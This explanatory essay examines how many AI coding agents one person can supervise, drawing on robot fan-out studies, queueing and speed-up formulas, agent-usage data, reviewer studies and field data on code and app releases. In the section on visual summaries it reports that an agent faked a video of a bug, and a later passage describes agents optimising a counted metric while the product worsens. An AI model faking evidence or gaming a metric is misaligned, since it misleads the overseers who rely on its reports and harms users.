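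The formula assumes that the robots are identical and that no robot's performance depends on another's. Coding agents working on the same application often break the second assumption. If one agent moves the tea shop's delivery options and another redesigns the card form, each page may look fine on its own, but the checkout may fail when someone tries to buy tea. For a mixed team, Crandall and colleagues check whether each robot can be left alone long enough for the person to attend to all the others. One agent that needs frequent attention can therefore limit how many others the person can supervise.

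The "plus one" counts the agent that the person is checking, which may have stopped work. In the first example, only five of the person's six agents are working at any moment if each one pauses for its check.

Fan-out also depends on how good the work has to be. Crandall and colleagues point out that a higher standard shortens the time a robot can be left alone. An owner who cares about every detail of the checkout would want to look at it more often than one who only needs it to take payments, and so could supervise fewer agents of the same ability.

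### Testing the formula with robots

In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood tested the idea in 2004 with simulated robots searching a maze. Eight people at a time raced for cash prizes, each with 18 robots and ten targets to find. The robots came in three types with the same controls, and the researchers measured the average number moving.

| Type of robot | Robots active, cluttered maze | Robots active, sparser maze |
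|---|---|---|
| Stops at the first obstacle | 1.46 | 1.84 |
| Bounces off obstacles | 2.94 | 3.36 |
| Plans a path around nearby obstacles | 5.11 | 9.09 |

People kept more robots busy when the robots were more capable or the maze was easier. The researchers couldn't time each interaction directly, because part of it happened in the user's head. They instead calculated it by dividing the average time a robot stayed active by the fan-out, the number of robots a person kept busy at once. All three types of robot had the same controls, so the interaction time should have been the same for each. In the two races, the differences were small enough to be due to chance, which supports the formula.

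It fitted less well in other races. On a smaller screen that made people scroll, the estimated effort rose by 25% to 46%, depending on the robot. A poor display can therefore reduce fan-out even with the same robots.

The researchers also found that slowing the robots down raised fan-out. People kept 1.62 bouncing robots active at the highest speed and 4.44 at the lowest, because a slow robot takes longer to get stuck. Similarly, a model that takes five hours on a page is easier to supervise than one that takes an hour, but it doesn't get more done. A company that judged its staff by how many agents they ran would therefore reward them for using slow ones.

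At first, Olsen and Wood estimated how long a robot could be left alone by placing it at random in the maze and timing how long it made progress. These estimates were consistently too high. Users saw robots heading for dead ends and redirected them early, and they gave robots short, easy goals because they didn't trust the robots with long ones.

A user also has to choose which robot to help, recall its situation, work out what it should do and tell it. Choosing and recalling take longer when there are more robots. Olsen and Goodrich suspected that recalling the situation limits fan-out more than anything else, however capable the robots are. Someone who switches between a checkout, a music program and a data analysis has to do this at every switch. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) offer a model of fan-out that they report is more accurate than those based on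 how long a robot can be left alone.

### Waiting for a person

The basic formula assumes that the person is always free when an agent needs attention. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time that a drone spends waiting, either because its operator is busy with another drone or because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help:

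fan-out = time alone / (time per check + waiting time) + 1

If agents that work alone for 50 minutes wait an average of 15 minutes for a 10-minute check, one person can supervise 3 of them instead of 6. In Cummings and Mitchell's simulations, waiting reduced the predicted number of drones one operator could control by up to 67%, mainly because operators failed to notice problems. Even in a highly automated system that needed the operator only for exceptions, waiting reduced the number by 36%.

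A drone that waits may miss its target or crash, so the researchers had good reason to give waiting time a lot of weight. A coding agent that finishes a page overnight can usually wait until morning, and the person can start other agents in the meantime. Notifications also keep the person from missing the end of a run, but they don't help when an agent is still working on the wrong design.

A person who notices every finished page may still have a queue of them. The simplest queueing model has one reviewer who takes the work in order. Work arrives at random, and the length of a review varies randomly around its average:

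average time until a verdict = average review time / (1 − share of time the reviewer is busy)

If each review takes 10 minutes and the reviewer is busy half the time, a finished page gets a verdict after 20 minutes on average. The average rises to 33 minutes when the reviewer is busy 70% of the time, and to 100 minutes at 90%. Keeping a reviewer busier therefore lengthens the wait, and it may make the reviews worse. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time.

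These waits depend on the model's assumptions. If every review took exactly 10 minutes, the wait at 90% would be 55 minutes instead of 100. The model also assumes that work keeps arriving at the same rate however long the queue gets. This fits agents that take the next job from a backlog without waiting for the last one to be reviewed.

If six agents each stop until someone has checked their work, the queue can never grow long. But if working and review times vary randomly around the earlier averages of 50 and 10 minutes, each agent waits an average of about 14 minutes for its check to begin. On average, about four agents are working instead of five, and the reviewer is idle about a fifth of the time. The basic formula's answer of 6 is therefore best treated as an upper limit.

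### The ceiling on speed-up

Fan-out measures how many agents a person can keep busy, but a shop or company may care more about how much faster the work gets done. Amdahl's law, a formula from computing, gives a limit:

speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

Here h is the share of the original working time that people still have to spend, and s is how many times faster agents do the rest. Suppose building the tea shop's site used to take 100 hours, and people spent 10 of those deciding what the owner wanted and trying the pages. If agents do the other 90 hours' work ten times faster, the whole job takes 19 hours, which is 5.3 times as fast. If they do it a hundred times faster, the speed-up is 9.2, and it can't exceed 10 however fast the agents are, because people still spend 10 hours.

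This assumes that people and agents take turns. If agents work on one project while the owner judges another, output can approach, but not exceed, ten times its old level even if the agents aren't instant.

The formula also assumes that the human part of the job always takes the same amount of time. If judging a stranger's work takes the owner twice as long as judging their own, the 10 hours become 20 and the ceiling falls to 5. If agents can use a checklist to handle half of the owner's decisions on every later job, the ceiling rises to 20. At OpenAI, Lopopolo estimated that building the team's product by hand would have taken ten times as long. If so, people spent at most about a tenth of the time they would have needed to build it by hand.

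### How long agents actually work alone

There are few reliable counts of how many agents people run at once. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes what the tools allow but doesn't survey what people do. The arrangements it describes range from a single agent, to several agents that each have their own working copy of the code, to a program that hands out jobs from a backlog while a person steps in only when something fails.

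There is better evidence on how long agents work between messages from a person. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses use of Claude Code. It measures a turn from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat.

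If a person takes 45 seconds to read the result of a median turn and reply, the formula gives a fan-out of 2. If a turn takes 45 minutes and checking it takes 5, the formula gives 10. So the same person might reasonably run two agents on some jobs and ten on others.

The longest turns grew steadily instead of jumping with each new model. Anthropic takes this as a sign that models could already work alone for longer than people let them. Similarly, users in the early robot experiments stepped in well before the robots got stuck. But some people may step in because they want to see the work before it goes further, and a more capable model wouldn't necessarily change that.

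New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving every step to watching for trouble. At Anthropic, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while success on the hardest tasks doubled.

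Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) adds data from about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026. A typical session had about four turns, and the agent took around ten actions per prompt. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and the agent made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. The agent took about 12 actions per prompt for people who seemed expert in the task, compared with 5 for novices. One plausible reason is that the experts explained what they wanted well enough for the agent to go further alone, though the data can't prove this.

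Both studies cover interactive sessions, in which a person is around to reply. The later study leaves out non-interactive runs, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of use, so agents left to work overnight are probably underrepresented. Newer models have also come out since the data ended.

A more recent figure comes from Google DeepMind, which reported in October that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Google as a whole also says that human developers review the code that AI generates, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*.

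The 88% is the share of changes that a person touches, not the share of working time, so it can't be used as h in the speed-up formula. Suppose 100 changes used to take two hours each. If 88 of them now need five minutes of a person's time, people spend under 4% of the original hours and the maximum speed-up is about 27 times. If the 88 need half an hour each, people spend 22% of the original hours and the maximum is about 4.5 times.

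### Steering for taste and steering for other reasons

DeepMind's figure also doesn't separate people who disliked a design from people who corrected a bug or approved a risky action. An earlier study, in which Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 times the agent stopped by itself, gives some idea of the mixture. The table's last column is a rough interpretation that goes beyond Anthropic's own categories.

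| Why the agent stopped | Share | What it needed |
|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | A preference, perhaps about taste |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Help with correctness |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | A preference or a missing fact |
| To ask for passwords or other access | 12% | Permission |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | Permission, often for safety |

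At most about half of these stops could have been about taste, and probably far fewer were, because a choice between approaches may be technical, such as which database to use. Nearly a quarter of the stops were about access or approval. People most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions). They also interrupted because it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%), or to change the requirements (5%).

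These figures may undercount corrections based on taste, because people often judge a design once it is finished. If the tea shop's owner waits for the page and then types "less purple", the message starts a new turn and doesn't count as an interruption.

Each kind of steering has a different remedy. The owner can grant access before a run begins and confine the agent to a test copy of the shop where it can't take real payments. Programs can check the arithmetic. But the agent can't learn from any of this whether the page suits the shop. As the other reasons for stopping become rarer, taste should make up a larger share of interventions, even if people spend no more time on it.

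That could still allow a much higher fan-out. Suppose the owner spends only 2 minutes of a 10-minute check on how the page looks and feels, and tests and permissions can replace the rest. With 50 minutes of work between checks, the fan-out rises from 6 to 26. In practice the gain would be smaller, because the owner still has to remember what each of the 26 agents is making.

### Whether a passing test ends the check

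Short checks let one person supervise more agents only if they still catch the faults. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people check a coding agent's work. Each of the 36 participants did six short programming tasks with an agent that wrote the code. The code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had an obvious defect that made the supplied tests fail. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect that broke one of the requirements but passed the tests. The researchers had told everyone that the tests covered only basic functions.

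Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the study had results, or 39%. A passing test rarely ended their scrutiny altogether, since they relied on it alone in only 6 of the 71 cases. In the other 65 they did something more, but it often wasn't the right thing:

- In 23 cases they made only general checks, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its own code.
- In 5 cases they tested a real risk, but not the one that mattered.
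- In 5 cases they produced evidence of the defect and didn't recognise it.
- In 4 cases they recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

One task was to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. A test with one charge and an equal refund would reveal the mistake, because the balance should be zero, but rerunning the example or testing with a cancelled charge wouldn't. The person had to think of the refund test, much as someone at the tea shop has to think to check that the total is still visible at the last step.

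People were almost as confident when they missed a silent defect as when they fixed one. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Confidence ratings are therefore a poor way to decide which work needs a second look. People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful, at least when compared with the same person's other ratings.

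Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on a task when they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. They presumably spent some of the extra time repairing the defect. Still, if each check took this long and agents worked for 50 minutes between checks, then by the fan-out formula the people who missed defects could supervise nine agents and the people who caught them only five. Counting agents per person would make the worse reviewers look more productive.

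Experience with programming helped. Beginners fixed about 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, but there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference. People fixed 28% of silent defects in the first half and 51% in the second, after the researchers had shown them the results of their first three tasks.

Seeing the agent fail may also make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct piece of work came in between. The second figure is based on only six people, so it is weak evidence. If the pattern holds, a reliable agent could be harder to supervise than people expect, because reviewers would be least prepared to catch a defect after a long run of good pages.

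The study didn't include silent defects without any tests, so it can't show whether the passing tests made people less careful. It was also about correctness, not taste. Many faults of feel are easier to find than the missing refund. For example, anyone who presses the tea shop's Pay button will notice the delay. But someone who only glances at a good-looking page without pressing the button could miss the delay and be just as confident.

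### Ways to save attention

A supervisor can save time by checking only a sample of the work. Suppose agents make 200 product pages for the tea shop overnight and the owner opens ten at random. If 30% of the pages share a fault, such as a description that runs off the screen, the owner has about a 97% chance of seeing it. If only two pages have the wrong picture, the chance of seeing either one is about 10%.

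Sampling therefore works well for faults that an agent repeats but badly for rare ones. The owner can correct a repeated fault once, in the agent's instructions, as Morris recommends. Sampling doesn't help with the checkout, because the shop has only one and every customer uses it.

Looking at several versions side by side also saves attention. An owner who compares four versions of a checkout at once has to recover the context only once, rather than each time the agent revises a single version. Choosing is also quick. The designers in Apple's experiment took about 12 seconds to rank a pair of pages, compared with about three and a half minutes to edit one.

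But training on those quick rankings gave the worst results, and picking one of four pages doesn't reveal a fault that all four share. Side-by-side versions are most useful early on, when the owner is choosing a general direction and the options really differ. Later, one comment such as "keep the total beside the card box" may be more useful than several choices.

Visual summaries could make each check shorter. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that tests don't always reduce the work of checking, because when an agent writes both the code and its tests, the person has to make sure that the tests capture what they wanted. Wang and colleagues suggest giving people visual previews and interactive summaries. These proposals are untested, but scrolling added effort in the robot races, which suggests that presentation matters.

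For the tea shop, a useful summary might be one strip of images showing every step of the checkout, with the response time written under each button. Without buying anything, the owner could spot the missing total in seconds and see that the Pay button takes too long to respond. The harness should make the pictures, not the agent. Luu's agent faked a video of a bug, and even an honest agent might choose the screens that look best. Still images wouldn't show jerky movement, so the owner would need to use the page now and then.

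In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that tools could also show what a passing test establishes and highlight the requirements that nobody has tested. Instead of a green tick, the owner might see that the prices are correct but that no one has tried the page on a phone. The owner could then spend a few minutes checking the part most likely to have a problem.

AI screening goes further by limiting which work a person sees. If an AI judge clears half the pages and the owner spends 10 minutes checking each of the rest, the owner's average time falls to 5 minutes per page. With 50 minutes of work between checks, the fan-out rises from 6 to 11. This counts only the owner's time, and any fault in a page the judge wrongly clears reaches customers.

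Long before AI judges existed, Olsen and Goodrich described the danger of relying on a bad measure of what needs attention. They imagined a security guard whose system shows whichever camera detects the most movement. In a windstorm, the guard sees only waving trees. Showing each camera in turn might work better, although a fast intruder could slip past between views.

An AI judge that overrates tidy pages might likewise send the owner every page with an unusual layout and clear a hundred dull ones. People who handle only exceptions also see less of the ordinary work, so they may not notice it slowly getting worse. The owner can guard against both problems by opening a few cleared pages at random each day. If those pages are dull or awkward, the judge's instructions need changing before the shop relies on it to clear more.

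## Field data and surveys: how much of the extra output reaches users

Companies whose agents produce more than people can check are already letting AI do some of the checking. One software company's records show this happening over ten months. Data from app stores and from GitHub, where developers store and share code, give some idea of how much of the extra work reaches users.

### A company that doubled its output

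In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output with AI within a year. The company measured output in merged pull requests per engineer per month. A merged pull request is a proposed code change that has been added to the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

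The average developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Developers began using AI in different months, so the researchers could compare the change in each one's output with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. On that comparison, AI multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5. The rest of the rise came in early 2026 for everyone at once, and the researchers can't tell from the data how much of it was due to AI.

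The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and features and bug fixes increased faster than routine maintenance. This is good evidence that engineers didn't game the target, for example by splitting their work into smaller pieces, but it doesn't show how useful the extra code was. The company also set no limit on AI spending, so other firms may gain less.

The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5 times. AI took over much of the reviewing:

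| Share of pull requests that received | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Only a human approval, without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

By these figures, people commented on about two thirds more pull requests than before, but the number that nobody reviewed rose about ninefold. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three a month and approved twice as many without comment.

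Review also took longer. Pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than pull requests of similar size by the same developer in the same month. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests with human comments took more than about 63 hours from start to finish. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026. The company's overall times recovered mainly because more changes skipped this kind of review.

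The share of pull requests that reverted (undid) an earlier change fell slightly. Each developer made about 1.4 times as many reverts as before, but total pull requests grew faster. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not suddenly collapse, but they don't rule out slower damage.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public AI code from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that had no trace of AI. For "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents, the rate fell below 30%. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before the researchers could detect any AI use, so agents can't explain the whole difference between the two groups.

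### Why revert rates miss dull or awkward products

The tea shop's late Pay button would affect a revert rate only if someone noticed the delay, traced it to a particular change and undid that change. Most customers would just press again or leave. An engineer who heard about the delay would probably write a fix, which counts as a new change rather than a revert.

A dull page is even less likely to show up as a reverted change. If a shop's checkout page has had a purple gradient since its first version, reverting the change that added the gradient would also remove the checkout. Nothing has broken, and there may be no earlier design that anyone preferred.

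These problems can also take months to appear. An opinion article from Knowledge at Wharton argues that teams that skip user research later face low adoption and distrust from customers. He and colleagues looked for bug fixes only in the two weeks after AI-written changes. The shop would be better able to detect an awkward checkout by counting abandoned orders, questions to support staff and customers who never return.

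### From lines of code to releases

The data from He and colleagues stop at the merged change. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) follow more than 100,000 GitHub developers through to the release, a version of a program packaged for people to use. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, because developers who seem not to use AI may be using it privately.

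The table shows how much each type of tool raised different measures of output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved set of changes.

| Measure | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside a developer | Agents working alone | Combined, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,630% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 150% |
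| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | – | 30% |

The combined column adds up effects from different groups of developers, so it doesn't describe any one group. Agents working alone account for 34 points of the rise in commits in that column but none of the rise in releases, because they can't publish a release themselves. Without those agents, commits rose about 145% and releases 30%, still a large gap.

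Counting releases can also understate progress, because a developer who puts twice as many improvements into each monthly release still makes one release a month. The average also combines tools with different effects. Claude Code raised releases by 29%, while the estimates for GitHub's agent and OpenAI's Codex were close to zero.

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage needs both the output of the previous stage and some human effort. With the values that best fit the autocomplete data, and human effort unchanged, the model gives:

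growth in a stage's output = (0.75 × u⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

Here u is the factor by which the work arriving from the previous stage increases. If twice as much arrives, the stage produces 1.43 times as much. Even with an unlimited supply, it would produce only 1.59 times as much, because people can't process the rest.

With autocomplete, lines of code rose 228%, so u is 3.28. Applying the formula five times gives rises of about 55% in files changed (51% measured), 30% in commits (36%), 19% in pull requests (11%), 13% in projects (14%) and 9% in releases (10%). The fit is close for a formula with two adjustable numbers, but the formula doesn't distinguish between kinds of human effort, so it can't show whether people were reviewing code, resolving conflicts or deciding that a screen looked wrong.

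### More apps, but no more use

Demirer and colleagues also counted new apps. Apple's store gained between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. On Google's store, a long decline in new apps partly reversed.

More new apps came out, but their total use in the first three months stayed flat or fell. The researchers totaled use separately for each month's new apps, counting downloads on Android and Chrome and ratings on Apple's store. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025.

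Demirer and colleagues infer that most of the extra apps reach hardly anyone, which is probably right. But the number of successful apps can rise even as a larger share fail. If the number of new apps doubled while the share reaching ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, a third more apps would reach that mark, though they would share the same total use with more competitors.

### Whether taste is the bottleneck

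Much of the drop in these figures comes before anyone judges a finished product, so they don't clearly show that taste, rather than the supply of code, now limits what people want to use. Lines of code grew about 17-fold, while commits grew less than threefold, and agents' wordy code may explain some of that difference. Code reviewers also mostly judge whether code is correct and easy to maintain, not how a screen feels.

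Taste could still matter between the pull request and the release, or between the release and lasting use. So could several other things, and each would leave different evidence:

| Possible bottleneck | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Code review | Releases increase when a company gives randomly chosen teams more reviewers |
| Integration | Finished changes wait because they conflict with one another or fail combined tests |
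| Coordination | Teams lose more of the gain than developers who work alone |
| Taste | Lasting use increases when randomly chosen teams get more of a designer's time |
| Weak demand | People like a new app when they try it but have no need for it |
| Limited user attention | New apps gain lasting users when a store promotes them at random |

The longer review times that He and colleagues found are some evidence for the first explanation. The app-store figures fit the last three about equally well, and Demirer and colleagues say they can't separate poor quality from users' difficulty in finding new apps. Delay could also explain some of the gap. Quartz (2026) points out that code may ship weeks or months after someone writes it, so that part may close by itself.

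An app store could investigate why new apps fail to gain users by showing a random selection of them to equal numbers of people, then recording who installs each app and who still uses it a month later. If the apps kept their users as well as established ones do, the main problem would be getting noticed. If people installed them but soon stopped using them, the store could ask whether something had broken, felt awkward or turned out to be unnecessary. If few people installed them, weak demand would be more likely, although a poor description or icon could have the same effect.

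### What design practitioners report

Design practitioners see problems that don't show up in code records. Nielsen Norman Group's *AI in UX*, published in October 2026, reports a survey of 521 people who work on user experience. Nearly all had AI tools at work, and 66% used at least one agentic tool. Their most common barrier to using AI was output quality, which 54% named. They used AI most for desk work, such as writing code, and least for work with users, where they would learn how people react to a design.

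Respondents said AI saved them time on nearly every kind of task. Pipeline Mag's *The Time AI Saves Designers Doesn't Stay With Them* (2026), an AI-written article about the survey, reports an average rating of 4.2 out of 5 for AI's effect on task time, where 3 means no change. That is a clear improvement, but the rating can't be converted into hours saved.

Their overall feelings about AI at work were milder, at 3.57 out of 5. Of those who left a comment, 69% said something negative, often about unreliable output or managers ordering them to use AI. Some said they had lost the saved time to higher expectations or to repairing colleagues' work. One described trying to fix "completely unusable prototypes made by a product manager".

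According to Pipeline Mag, 226 respondents left comments, so about 156 people, or 30% of the sample, wrote something negative. The other 295 left no comments, so we can't tell how many of them agreed with the criticism. The survey recruited through the consultancy's own channels, which may have attracted people with unusually high standards for usability.

Self-reports are good evidence of what frustrates people and where they think their time goes, but poor evidence of how much time AI saves. In an earlier METR trial, cited by Quartz, developers using AI believed they had finished 20% faster but had taken 19% longer. The trial tested early-2025 tools, so it is weak evidence of how today's agents affect speed, but people can still misjudge how fast they work.

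Measured times are also incomplete. In Figma's trial, Stewart and colleagues timed one person doing one task. If a product manager saves an hour on a prototype but a designer then spends two hours repairing it, a trial like this would record a saving even though the team lost an hour. Trials have also become harder to run. METR (2026) reported in February that more developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and that it couldn't reliably time people who ran several agents at once.

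### What this means for different products

Nielsen (2026), in *What UX Tasks Will AI Be Able to Do, and When?*, expects AI to master design tasks in order, starting with those whose results are easiest to verify. The same order is a reasonable guide to which products agents can build with little supervision.

Converting existing code is among the easiest work to check. If the tea shop moves its ordering program to another programming language, the old program supplies the expected answer for every order. An agent can run a million orders through both versions and investigate each difference. People then only have to decide what to do where the old program was wrong. Old code without such a check is less promising. At the company in He and colleagues' study, adopting AI raised output by about 44% in code projects started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, an increase too small to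 distinguish from zero.

Internal tools don't have to attract users, and employees can complain to the people responsible. Long unattended runs therefore make sense if the tests are strong and a few staff try the result before everyone has to use it. Poor feel still wastes time. If 200 employees each fill in a form ten times a day and a clumsy layout adds five seconds, the company loses nearly three hours of work a day. This loss won't show up in usage figures, because employees can't switch to a competitor's form. Demirer and colleagues' data leave out internal software, so they may miss some of AI's gains.

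Routine business software often uses a design system, a company's collection of approved components and rules for combining them. Designers have already chosen the colours, spacing and loading indicators, so agents can reuse those decisions on every page. A program can reject any button that isn't in the system. It also helps here if pages look alike, because someone who has learned one page can use the next.

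A design system doesn't determine which information a page should show first or the order of the steps. A person could approve one good list, one form and one report, let agents build the other pages from those examples, and check a sample. This division of work fits Nielsen's forecast that AI will draft screens for experts to revise in 2026 and make variations within a design system in 2027.

Consumer apps and games need more human feedback because people can easily choose something else. More than 3,000 new apps appear on Apple's store each day, so an app that works but feels ordinary gives people little reason to switch to it. Agents can still handle saved progress, translated menus and support for different phones with fairly little help.

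The number of people available to play a game may limit how many versions can be judged for feel. Suppose a studio has ten testers who can each judge six versions a day, and it wants five opinions on each version. It can evaluate 12 versions a day. If its agents produce 100 every night, 88 go unplayed, so a better way of choosing the 12 would help more than extra agents. This problem doesn't apply to every consumer product, since users of a tax calculator, for example, care mostly about correct answers.

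### Live tests as feedback after release

A company can also release a product and let users' behaviour guide the agents. No employee has to review every version, but the feedback still comes from people, in this case customers who run into faults while trying to do something else.

Slow results limit how many agents such tests can keep busy. With 100 checkout customers a day, the tea shop needs about twelve weeks to detect a small improvement, so it can run about four such comparisons a year, however many agents it has. More agents could give it better designs to choose from, but the number of customers would still limit how many it could test.

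Bad versions harm the customers who see them. Suppose an agent's new checkout lowers the share of customers who pay from 60% to 50%. If half the customers see each version, the shop needs about eight days to detect the fall and loses about 38 sales. If the share falls only to 57%, the shop needs about twelve weeks and loses about 127 sales. The milder fault does more harm in total because it takes much longer to find. Showing new versions to a tenth of customers reduces the daily harm but makes the test even slower. For a product that handles medicines or large payments, even a short test of a bad version could be unacceptable.

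Large companies can run many tests at once, but some useless changes are then likely to look like improvements by chance. At the usual 5% significance level, a change that does nothing has a 2.5% chance of looking like an improvement. If agents test 20 such changes, the chance that at least one looks better is about 40%. An agent that keeps every apparent winner will gradually add changes that don't help, so the company should repeat a test before accepting its result.

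Live tests also favour changes that improve whatever the company can count quickly. Hiding the tea shop's contact link would reduce messages to support staff, which might look as if customers were having fewer problems. People spend longer in a game when its levels are absorbing, but also when its menus are slow. An agent that optimises either figure could make the product worse while the figure improves.

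The shop can reduce this risk by keeping a small group of customers on the old version for several months and comparing how many customers return in each group. It can also ask a few people to buy tea while someone watches. Within ten minutes they may explain why a page is confusing, which the shop would not learn from twelve weeks of sales figures.
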